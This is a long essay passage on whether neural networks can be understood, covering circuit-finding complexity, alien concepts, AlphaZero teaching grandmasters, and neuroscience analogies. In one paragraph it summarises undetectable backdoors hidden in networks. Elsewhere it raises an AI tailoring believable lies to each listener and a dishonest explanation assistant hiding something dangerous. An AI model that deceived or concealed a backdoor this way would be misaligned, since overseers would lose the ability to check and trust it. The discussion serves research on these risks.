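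In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two graphics chips and calculated limits for a test network with about a billion weights. The network had only one hidden layer, and they did not prove that it did anything useful. They also obtained a complete proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers. They report that the main obstacle is the chips' memory.

Researchers still cannot guarantee the worst-case behaviour of a large language model itself. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) explains that some of the available guarantees instead cover a filter placed around the model, some are statistical statements about a particular range of prompts, and some cover rules that a monitor enforces while the model runs.

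Verifiers also prove modest properties, most often that small changes to a picture don't change the label the network gives it. Nobody has a formula for "helps with a crime" that a verifier could check. For language models, the lack of such formulas may be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

So verification can be feasible in practice even though the general problem is NP-complete, at least for some networks and some properties. That doesn't mean it is feasible in general. Verifiers went from networks with about 13,000 weights in 2017 to one with 138 million by 2025, but only on favourable questions. The best tool in 2025 still left many questions about much smaller networks unsettled.

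### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to look for circuits. They join a network to a copy of a proposed circuit, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a small amount. If the outputs can't differ by more than that for any picture within some distance of a given one, the circuit is faithful over that whole region, which contains infinitely many pictures. They also let the activations of the parts left out of the circuit vary over all the values they could take, instead of fixing them at zero or an average.

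A circuit can be minimal in four senses. Suppose a network adds six parts: y, x, x, x + y, x + y and y + y. Each input is 0 or 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The last five parts cancel, so the sum is y.

All six parts are quasi-minimal, because the total is wrong without the first part. The first three are locally minimal, because y + x + x equals y and removing any one of them makes the total wrong. Removing both copies of x at once, however, still leaves y. The second and fourth parts, x and x + y, are subset-minimal, because they add up to y and neither equals y alone. The first part alone is the smallest circuit.

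Stronger kinds of minimality require more computation. For a network with a thousand parts, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of a million, and each check may be a difficult verification problem. In tests on standard image classifiers, the method certified circuits over whole regions of inputs, whereas circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the picture. The method is limited by what verifiers can handle, so it doesn't yet offer such guarantees for large language models. But it shows that global faithfulness, the hardest requirement in the theory, is attainable over small input regions for some real networks.

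### Proving that something is unnecessary

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies the related question of whether one can remove a sensor or a data field from a system without ever changing its decisions. One can show that an input matters by finding two cases that differ only in that input and lead to different decisions, but showing that it doesn't matter requires ruling out every such pair. Simas proves that, even for systems that choose between only two actions, deciding whether an input can be removed is coNP-complete, which means that it is as hard as showing that an NP-complete problem has no solution.

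One example is a classifier for handwritten digits that uses 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible levels of brightness. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions. Reproducing its decisions on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images took 15. For each of the four extra blocks, there are two images that differ only in that block and get different labels. Some of these images look nothing like handwriting, so 11 blocks may be enough for a post office that only scans real digits.

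Because the classifier is a decision tree with 121 leaves, Simas could compare the leaves instead of checking 4.3 billion images. More generally, the audit is manageable if the parts of a system interact only in small overlapping groups, since the computation then grows exponentially with the size of the largest group rather than the size of the whole system. But somebody has to find this structure and prove that it exists. Although the result concerns a system's inputs and not the neurons inside it, researchers who want certainty when they delete parts of a network face the same asymmetry.

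Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, had already compared multi-layer perceptrons with simpler models on questions about inputs. One such question is which input values form the smallest set that fixes a decision, whatever the other values are. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding this set is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, so here too making a network shallow doesn't remove the worst cases.

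### From possible networks to trained ones

A stronger impossibility result would have to describe networks that someone could obtain by training. The closest result comes from cryptography. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks, which makes it possible to change the decision on any input by altering the input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish these networks from networks without a backdoor, even with access to all the weights and training data. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee about a network from an untrusted source. But the developer chose part of the network's random starting point in order to hide something, which people don't do in ordinary training.

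To settle the matter for ordinary networks, someone could prove that, for a realistic kind of data and a standard training procedure, finding small faithful circuits in the trained networks is at least as hard as breaking a trusted cryptographic code. This would extend the in-principle argument from worst cases to networks people use, but only for the kind of circuit covered by the proof. A proof might also support the opposite view by showing that training tends to produce networks whose parts interact in small groups, which would make many of the hard questions manageable.

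In the meantime, experiments could measure how close the quick methods come to finding the smallest circuit. In a network with 25 neurons, a computer can find the smallest circuit for each input by checking all 33.5 million possibilities. Researchers could compare the quick methods' results with these answers in trained networks, networks with random weights, and networks built from hard logical formulas. For larger networks, they could translate the local problem into logic, as Adolfi and colleagues propose, and use the programs that engineers use to check chip designs. These programs often solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables but can fail on specially constructed ones with a few hundred.

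The key measurement is how the time needed to find the smallest circuits grows with the size of the network. If it grew as steeply for trained networks as for the constructed ones, the hardness theorems would describe a practical limit, and people would have to give up on finding those circuits. If it grew slowly up to tens of thousands of neurons, the theorems would still be true, but trained networks of that size would not be among the hard cases.

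## Could networks use concepts that people cannot grasp?

If a future AI system found a small, faithful circuit for every important behaviour of a network and wrote an explanation, the difficulty of the search would no longer be an obstacle. People would still have to understand the explanation. Some philosophers and scientists think people might be unable to, however short it was, because the network might use concepts that human minds cannot form.

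### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can probably think about things that rats can't, and people can think about electrons, which monkeys can't. McGinn sees no reason to think humans are free of such limits. He describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It might wonder why water boils, but it could never arrive at the idea of atoms, so the physical world would always puzzle it.

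McGinn used the idea to argue that people will never understand how brains produce consciousness. He admitted that a long history of failure suggests this but does not prove it. He also cited John Locke's similar claim that the true science of matter would always be beyond human beings, and conceded that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses finding a true theory with grasping it intuitively. Physicists can calculate how a particle behaves when it is, loosely speaking, in two places at once, even though this may never make intuitive sense to anyone. McGinn's evidence is mostly that consciousness seems baffling and eerie. At most, this shows that the correct theory would feel wrong, but he needs to show that nobody could find it. The reply is convincing, though Vlerick and Boudry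 accept that it doesn't prove humans can find every true theory. If an engineer could use a theory to work out on paper what any change to a network would do, they would have most of what people want from interpretability, even if the theory never felt natural.

### Yampolskiy on incomprehensibility

Besides unexplainability, Yampolskiy argues for "incomprehensibility", the claim that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no human can completely understand any explanation that is 100 per cent accurate. One of his reasons is the gap in intelligence. Adults tell small children that babies come from a shop instead of giving them an accurate explanation, and Yampolskiy expects a superintelligent system to be at least as far above adults as adults are above small children. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ of 250, since nobody has ever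 scored that high.

But IQ only ranks people against each other. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 would occur in about one person in 10²³. That describes how rare the person is, not how difficult a concept is. The comparison with children is better, but most children later learn what they couldn't follow at four. The physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, therefore prefers to compare us with cats, which can't be taught calculus.

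Yampolskiy also argues from the number of states a mind can be in. A human mind can't have a different state for every state of a mind that has more of them, just as pigeons can't each have their own pigeonhole when there are more pigeons than holes. He concludes that people can never fully understand a mind with more states than their own.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because we can understand a machine without having a separate thought for each of its states. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each could store ten bits, the brain would have 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ possible states. A counter with 10¹⁶ binary digits would have vastly more, but it is easy to understand completely. At each step, it turns the ones at its right-hand end into zeros and the zero just before them into a one. From this rule, we can tell what the counter will do next in any state, and that its third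 digit from the right changes every fourth step. People understand ordinary computers in the same way, by describing them at the higher of Marr's levels. A network may have no such rule, but then it is hard to understand because it has no short description. That is a problem of complexity, and it would remain even if human minds had more states.

Yampolskiy also draws a comparison from automata theory. A machine with fixed memory can't check whether the brackets match in texts of every length, because it may need to remember more open brackets than its memory can hold. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. But anyone with a pencil can keep a tally of open brackets, and Yampolskiy concedes that people given infinite time would belong to the same class of automata as the machines. The comparison therefore depends on an empirical claim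 about how much people can do with the time and tools they have.

Finally, Yampolskiy treats an explanation as a proof that a decision was right. For example, a proof that a chess program's queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves would explain the sacrifice. Gödel showed that some true mathematical statements have no proof, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. However, people who study a network usually want to know why it made a decision, right or wrong. The record of the network's arithmetic, however unhelpful, always proves that it had to give that output, so Gödel's theorem is no obstacle here.

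### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

These arguments leave open whether people can grasp a network's concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar concept that a machine might use. Some may be new to people, who could learn them with effort or a good explanation. Others might be "alien", so that nobody can translate them into terms people understand. The paper sets out the optimists' assumption as two principles. The strong principle of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", though they may need time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. The weak principle holds that they can understand most of the important behaviour.

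Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak principle. If most of the concepts behind a model's behaviour were alien, they argue, researchers could locate them in the network but couldn't explain them to anyone, and people who want to make AI safe should consider working on something else. They are right about explanation, but a verifier can sometimes provide a guarantee even if nobody understands the network's concepts.

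They do not argue that either principle is true, but call on others to make the principles precise and then prove them. Nobody has yet defined an explanatory complexity class. Until somebody does, an optimist can dismiss any failure by saying the system belongs to a higher class.

The idea goes back to the physicist David Deutsch, who believes that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", according to Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* Any general-purpose computer with enough memory can imitate any other, and Deutsch thinks human understanding is universal in a similar way. If he is right, the comparison with cats fails, because people have crossed a threshold that cats have not, and no higher threshold exists. But the analogy with computers isn't enough to support his view, because someone with unlimited time and paper could carry out every step of any network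 by hand and still have no idea why it gave its answers, like the owner of a second copy of the bank's classifier.

### Do networks have alien concepts?

Image classifiers are the clearest examples of networks that use patterns people don't notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered thousands of photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, but a classifier mistook a dog, for instance, for a cat. They labelled each photograph with the classifier's wrong answer, so the altered dog was labelled "cat", and trained a new network on these photographs alone. The new network recognised unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained faint patterns that really do distinguish cats from dogs. People can't see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound, but as Boudry points out in The Conversation, they can detect both with instruments. Likewise,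 a pattern too faint to see may be easy to understand once somebody has measured it.

Schwartz gives the example of top quarks, particles that decay almost at once. Physicists traditionally identify them by looking for familiar signs in the debris, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. Networks trained on simulated collisions identify top quarks significantly better. Researchers can extract a few simple measurements from such a network, but Schwartz writes that the network always does better than these measurements alone. He expects this gap to widen, and thinks machines may use concepts that are more powerful than symmetry and that humans will never understand.

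The extra accuracy might come from such a concept or from many small corrections, each of which a physicist could follow. We can't tell which by comparing the scores. Schwartz's forecast also relied on networks becoming about ten times larger every year. At that rate, a model with 540 billion weights in 2022 would have been followed by models with thousands of trillions by 2026, but the largest now have a few trillion.

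There is also evidence that networks arrive at human concepts independently. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that its activations accurately predict many concepts that human players use. This shows that the information is present but not that AlphaZero uses it. A search for human concepts also cannot show what else AlphaZero has learned.

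### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had rejected, and looked for a direction v in its activations such that

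v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and the rejected continuations. In other words, the concept is always at least as strongly present in the chosen plan. (For plans that avoid something, the sign is reversed.) Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

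This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways. First, for each candidate, they collected other positions in which AlphaZero's choice satisfied the same conditions. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They kept a candidate only if the training helped on the test positions, and this removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Second, they tried to rebuild each remaining candidate from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and dropped it unless AlphaZero's games gave consistently better results. This removed 27.1 per cent of those that were left. Fewer than 18 in every thousand candidates survived both filters.

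Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
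|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson to 24 out of 51 afterwards. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour helps White because the advanced pawn weakens Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, whereas without the pawn move White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

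These results are encouraging but weak. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant. By a cruder test that counts only rises and falls, at least eight of the ten changed scores would have risen about one time in 18 even if the lessons had made no difference. Each player studied different concepts, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The lessons may also have simply taught the players to look for strange moves, though grandmasters already do that. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to rule this out, but there wasn't one. A 2023 preprint of the study described AlphaZero's new knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but the 2025 version calls the result a proof of concept.

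Even a much larger study of this kind couldn't show that AlphaZero has no concepts that people cannot grasp, because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but a concept that only a stronger player could learn would also have failed the test.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters understood. They found more of AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggest that they appreciated its plans. But the researchers found the concepts difficult to put into words, and described one only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The ideas in the bishop puzzle, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, are all familiar, but AlphaZero combined them in a way that strong players tend to dismiss. If its other new ideas are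 similar, they are unfamiliar to people but not closed to them in McGinn's sense.

### From chess to physics

According to Newsroom America's summary of the November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article, Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because, in his view, the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

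Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the AlphaZero study, now uses interpretability research to pass on at least some of a network's knowledge to people. Kim's approach borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's concept of the zone of proximal development, which is what learners can do with help but not yet alone. The study therefore needed grandmasters, who were more likely than amateurs to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas.

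The article points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues. A grandmaster doesn't need a theory to find a winning move, but a physicist who has learned from examples to guess a network's predictions can't yet say which law of nature, if any, lies behind them.

### One person, a community or an assistant

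The argument from human limits is most persuasive if the person trying to understand works alone and without notes. By that standard, hardly anyone understands how to multiply two ten-digit numbers. Schwartz, despite his pessimism, stresses how much physicists depend on notation such as Feynman diagrams, simple drawings that stand for long calculations. A community can also understand more than any one of its members. Around a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups in hundreds of papers, and perhaps nobody has read them all, but each part was understood by somebody.

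In *The end of science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and Taner Edis argue that people can keep combining such aids in new ways. They challenge anyone who believes in a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination would help. This is a fair demand of an argument that understanding is impossible in principle, and nobody has met it for a neural network. But it is so hard to meet that the lack of such a demonstration gives little reason to expect that people will understand any particular network.

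The newest aid is an AI system that explains other AI systems. There is a good case that people who rely on one can gain real understanding. Most people learned what they know about atoms from teachers and books, and we don't usually say that they merely trust their teachers. A good explanation helps people solve new problems on their own, as the grandmasters could to some extent. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would help them learn why their ideas fail.

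The opposing case is that people would only be trusting a machine. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to each listener, and that people used to accepting its answers wouldn't notice when those answers became wrong or manipulative. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between believing an oracle because it has usually been right and believing a claim because of the content of the explanation. Someone may be relying only on the oracle's track record even if it speaks in plain English. An explanation can also make intuitive sense and still be wrong, as Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, did for centuries.

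Which case is right depends on what people can check for themselves. Suppose an assistant tells a loan officer that the bank's classifier subtracts two extra points for every $10,000 of debt above $30,000. The officer can use this rule to predict an applicant's score, run the classifier to check, and try cases the assistant didn't suggest. If the predictions keep coming true, the officer understands this part of the classifier, even though the assistant found the rule. If the assistant says only that it has examined the classifier and found it fair, the officer can only trust the assistant.

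An explanation of a large language model might have 100,000 parts, too many for people to check. If they tested 300 parts chosen at random and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of all the parts were wrong. They would understand those 300 parts and have good evidence about the rest, which may be enough to predict the model's ordinary behaviour. But as many as 1,000 parts could still be wrong, and a dishonest assistant might need only one of them to hide something dangerous.

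### Looking for a concept that nobody can learn

People may fail to learn a concept because it is alien or because it is very complicated. To tell these apart, researchers could look for concepts that are easy for machines but not for people. They would choose components that strongly affect a network's behaviour, including any that seem hard to teach, and check that a small network can learn each component's concept from a few examples. Groups of people would then spend weeks studying each concept with instruments, notation and AI tutors, while a comparison group studied random examples with the same help. Everyone would be tested on new cases without the tutor, and those who passed would try to teach the concept in words to someone else.

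If people learned nearly all the concepts, weak explanatory optimism would be well supported for that network. If no teaching method helped them do better than the comparison group on many concepts that small networks learned easily, that would be strong evidence of alien concepts. It wouldn't prove that nobody could ever learn them, because someone might invent a better notation. Repeating the test with more capable networks would show whether the share of concepts that people fail to learn grows.

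Physicists could test Schwartz's prediction more directly by extracting further measurements from the networks that identify top quarks, keeping only those they could explain to colleagues, and seeing how much of the networks' advantage these recovered. If the remaining gap shrank steadily as they added measurements, the advantage would consist of many small things that people can understand. If the gap stayed the same after years of work, while a small network could learn whatever was missing, Schwartz would have a much better case.

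## What does the study of brains suggest?

People doubted that they could understand their own brains long before anyone trained a large network. According to a popular saying, if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. *Modern Adage* (O'Toole, 2016) traced the saying to a 1977 book by George Pugh, who credited it to his father, Emerson Pugh, and dated it to around 1938.

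The saying relies on two meanings of "understand". A brain can't hold a record of its own state down to the last synapse and still have room for anything else, but knowing how a brain works might take far less room. For example, many home computers of the early 1980s used the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 main transistors. Each transistor has three terminals, and two bytes are enough to name the wire at each terminal, so a list of all the connections takes about 21 kilobytes. A computer with 64 kilobytes of memory could store that list in a third of the space, although it could never store a full copy of its memory and anything else. The saying is true of complete records, but people quote it as if it were about knowing how the brain works. It is an even weaker argument about artificial networks, because the people who study them are not trying to understand themselves.

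### From a broken radio to a microchip

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells kill themselves, was puzzled that his field seemed to understand the process less as it published more. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined colleagues trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory would find that the music stops without the long metal aerial. Another would show that the aerial is unnecessary and that a graphite object is essential. They would argue until someone discovered the switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. They could then replace a visibly burnt part, but they couldn't repair a radio whose parts were out of tune, because mistuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections.

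An engineer could repair the radio. Lazebnik thought this was because engineers describe circuits in a precise, quantitative language, while biologists draw arrows between the proteins they study. To those who said that cells are too complex to describe this way, Lazebnik replied that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one. Lazebnik added that how complex something seems depends on who is looking at it. The inside of the radio, for example, would overwhelm most biologists but not an engineer.

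Lazebnik imagined his biologists' results, but *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports real ones, obtained by applying the methods of neuroscience to the 6502 microprocessor. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so Jonas and Kording studied the chip while it started each one.

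They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors were each essential to only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, and have no special connection with any game. But a neuroscientist who found something similar in a brain might conclude that certain cells were dedicated to a single behavior.

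Their other analyses were no more helpful:

| Analysis | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | There are several types of transistor | There is one physical type, wired in different ways |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond to brightness | The ones shown have no direct role in setting it |
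| Compare transistors in pairs | They act almost independently | Large groups are strongly coordinated |
| Average the activity in each region | The chip has rhythms like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator, which holds results, doesn't affect the other registers | It does |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

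Students of electrical engineering learn that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, has an arithmetic unit carry it out, and stores the result. None of the analyses led to an account like this, even though Jonas and Kording had complete data. They concluded only that neuroscientists wouldn't understand the chip with their current approaches. The experiment can't be evidence that understanding is impossible, since people designed the chip and teach others how it works.

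A pessimist can reply that the 6502 is understandable only because its designers built it from modules, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether such a hierarchy can summarise the brain. Nobody knows this about large trained networks either. The experiment is a reason to distrust some methods, but it doesn't show whether better ones would find anything.

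### How fair was the test?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's objection that any number of programs can run on the same computer chip, but in a brain "the software is the hardware". This weakens the experiment with single transistors, because *Donkey Kong* came on a cartridge and nobody could have found it in the chip. A trained network stores everything it has learned in its weights, so removing part of it should reveal more than removing a transistor, as it did when Nanda and colleagues removed the dials from the modular addition network.

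Even so, many tools for studying networks closely resemble the ones that failed on the chip. Switching off a neuron is equivalent to making a lesion, and describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it is equivalent to measuring what neuroscientists call its tuning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a property in a network's activations, are essentially the same as a method neuroscientists already used on brain scans. The results for brightness are a warning about these tools, because they show that a part can respond reliably to something without being there to compute it.

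Jonas and Kording thought they would have done better with a theory. If they had known that the chip contains circuits for addition, they could have looked for those circuits. Nanda and colleagues used a similar guess, about trigonometry, to explain how a neural network does modular addition.

Jonas and Kording also recommended trying out methods on processors before relying on them for brains. Interpretability researchers could do the same without leaving neural networks, because anyone can rewrite a chip as a network. Engineers can build all of a processor's logic from NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise output 1. For inputs a and b, that is

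1 − max(0, a + b − 1),

which takes one neuron of the kind in the loan classifier. A network of several thousand such neurons, feeding its activations back into itself, could do everything the 6502 does. Researchers who didn't know its origin could then try to explain it. If their tools missed the registers and the adder, the same tools' failures on a trained network would be weak evidence that the network has no explanation.

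### Many circuits with one rhythm

A small group of neurons in a lobster produces a steady rhythm for its stomach muscles. Three kinds of neuron fire in bursts, always in the same order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the circuit's connections and neurons must be set to produce this rhythm. They simulated a version with three neurons and seven connections. They tried every combination of five or six possible strengths for each connection and five or six versions of each neuron, a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

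Of these, 452,516 produced a rhythm that matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 measured features. The successful circuits had little else in common, and most of their connections ranged from absent to extremely strong. Biologists use the term degeneracy when different structures do the same job. Because of it, nobody can work out the mechanism from the rhythm, and researchers who average their measurements over many animals may describe a circuit that no animal has.

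The successful circuits did share some features. One connection was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters, and the circuit's speed depended mainly on its pacemaker neuron. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of the same circuit, built 100 different models with similar rhythms. Changes to the neurons' own electrical properties disrupted all of them more than changes to the connections did. So people can find general rules for circuits that differ in nearly every detail. But all these circuits are simulated. Prinz and colleagues took their results to suggest that the circuits of real animals may also vary widely. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues examine that conclusion critically in *Models wagging the dog*, using their own experiments and models.

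Neural networks also show degeneracy, as in the "clock" and "pizza" methods of modular addition and the 85 circuits for XOR. Researchers can read a network's weights, so they don't have to guess its mechanism from its behaviour. The main lesson from the lobster for them is that an explanation of one network may be wrong for another that behaves the same way, so they may have to repeat some of the work for each new model.

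### The worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* usually has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical connections), according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). Forty years later, nobody can explain all of the worm's behaviour from this map. Pessimists argue that if 302 neurons are too many to understand, there is little hope for a network with hundreds of thousands.

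But the map leaves out much of what determines the worm's behaviour. It shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly they affect each other or whether one excites or inhibits the next. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) notes that nobody knew how strongly a gap junction affects a neuron compared with a chemical synapse. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons with light while recording activity in the rest of the worm's head, and measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals differed from what models based on the anatomy had predicted, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside the synapses.

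A comparable map of the loan classifier would show that debt feeds into both neurons and that both feed into the score, but it would contain none of the numbers, so we couldn't tell whether debt helps or harms an applicant. The worm does show that a wiring diagram is not an explanation, but it is poor evidence that people who study networks will fail, because they have had all the numbers from the start.

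### The Human Brain Project

The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Its founder, Henry Markram, hoped to simulate an entire human brain. When the project ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced a detailed brain atlas and shared computing tools, but it had not simulated an entire human brain.

People disagree about why the project failed. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against it in 2014, and many critics thought nobody knew enough about neurons and their connections to build a brain from the bottom up. Others blamed the management, and a mediator's report in 2015 criticised both the project's governance and the expectations it had raised. Some supporters deny that it failed, because they regard the atlas and the tools as its real purpose.

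The project has little bearing on artificial networks if the critics were right about the missing knowledge, since none of that knowledge is missing for artificial networks, and it has no bearing if the management was to blame. Anyone who copies a network's file already has a perfect simulation of it, so if the project had succeeded, neuroscientists would have been roughly where interpretability researchers are when they start work. Some writers on AI safety nevertheless cite the project as a warning to people who hope to understand AI agents from the inside.

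### Counting experiments

Even with a perfect simulation, working out what each part does could take too many experiments. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, imagines a researcher who knows all of an animal's wiring and can record, stimulate or silence any neuron. One task is to find the smallest set of neurons that is enough for some behaviour. Ramaswamy proves that no efficient method can always do this, or answer five similar questions, unless every problem in NP can also be solved efficiently. An exact simulation of the animal wouldn't help. Ramaswamy also writes that the number of experiments has to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but that conclusion requires a stronger assumption. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, add that even finding an approximately correct circuit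 is hard.

Ramaswamy also points out that most animals have more neurons than they have seconds to live. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so an experimenter who silenced a different neuron every second would reach only 3 per cent of the human brain's 86 billion. This problem is much less serious for artificial networks, because they don't die and people can copy them. A chip that ran ten tests a second could switch off each of the 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in turn in about 13 hours. A thousand such chips could test every pair of neurons in about four months.

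The proofs are about abstract circuits rather than measured brains, so they apply to artificial networks but add no evidence from biology. Adolfi and van Rooij explicitly include artificial systems. These results came before the theorems on circuit discovery and have the same limitation, that the hard cases may not be the ones that evolution or training produces. Ramaswamy finds it worrying that the hard circuits in the proof look simple, and expects more complicated ones to be at least as hard. That is a guess, since a circuit can look simple and still be one that no animal would have. Ramaswamy also shows that some questions are easy. In a brain with a hundred billion neurons, it would take about 40 experiments to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one necessary neuron.

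### Predictions from the fly's wiring

The best evidence for optimism comes from fruit flies. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to predict what neurons do without using recordings from any of them. They modelled 45,669 neurons in the fly's visual system, using connections from microscope images. They did not know how quickly each neuron reacts or how strong a single synapse is, but they assumed that both depend only on the type of neuron. With only 64 types, this left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. They set these numbers by training the model on films to detect motion, which biologists believe this part of the brain does.

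They then compared the model's neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experimenters had established for 32 types of cell whether they respond more to a scene getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction from the ten best versions of the model was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, two families of neurons that respond to movement in a particular direction. With the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, instead of values learned from the task, the models still predicted the responses to brightness accurately but predicted those to direction poorly. Models trained on the same task with only a rough map of which types of cell connect also did badly.

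In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the wiring of the fly's visual system to predict that six of its cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and that they probably detect the orientation of edges. Experimenters can now test these predictions.

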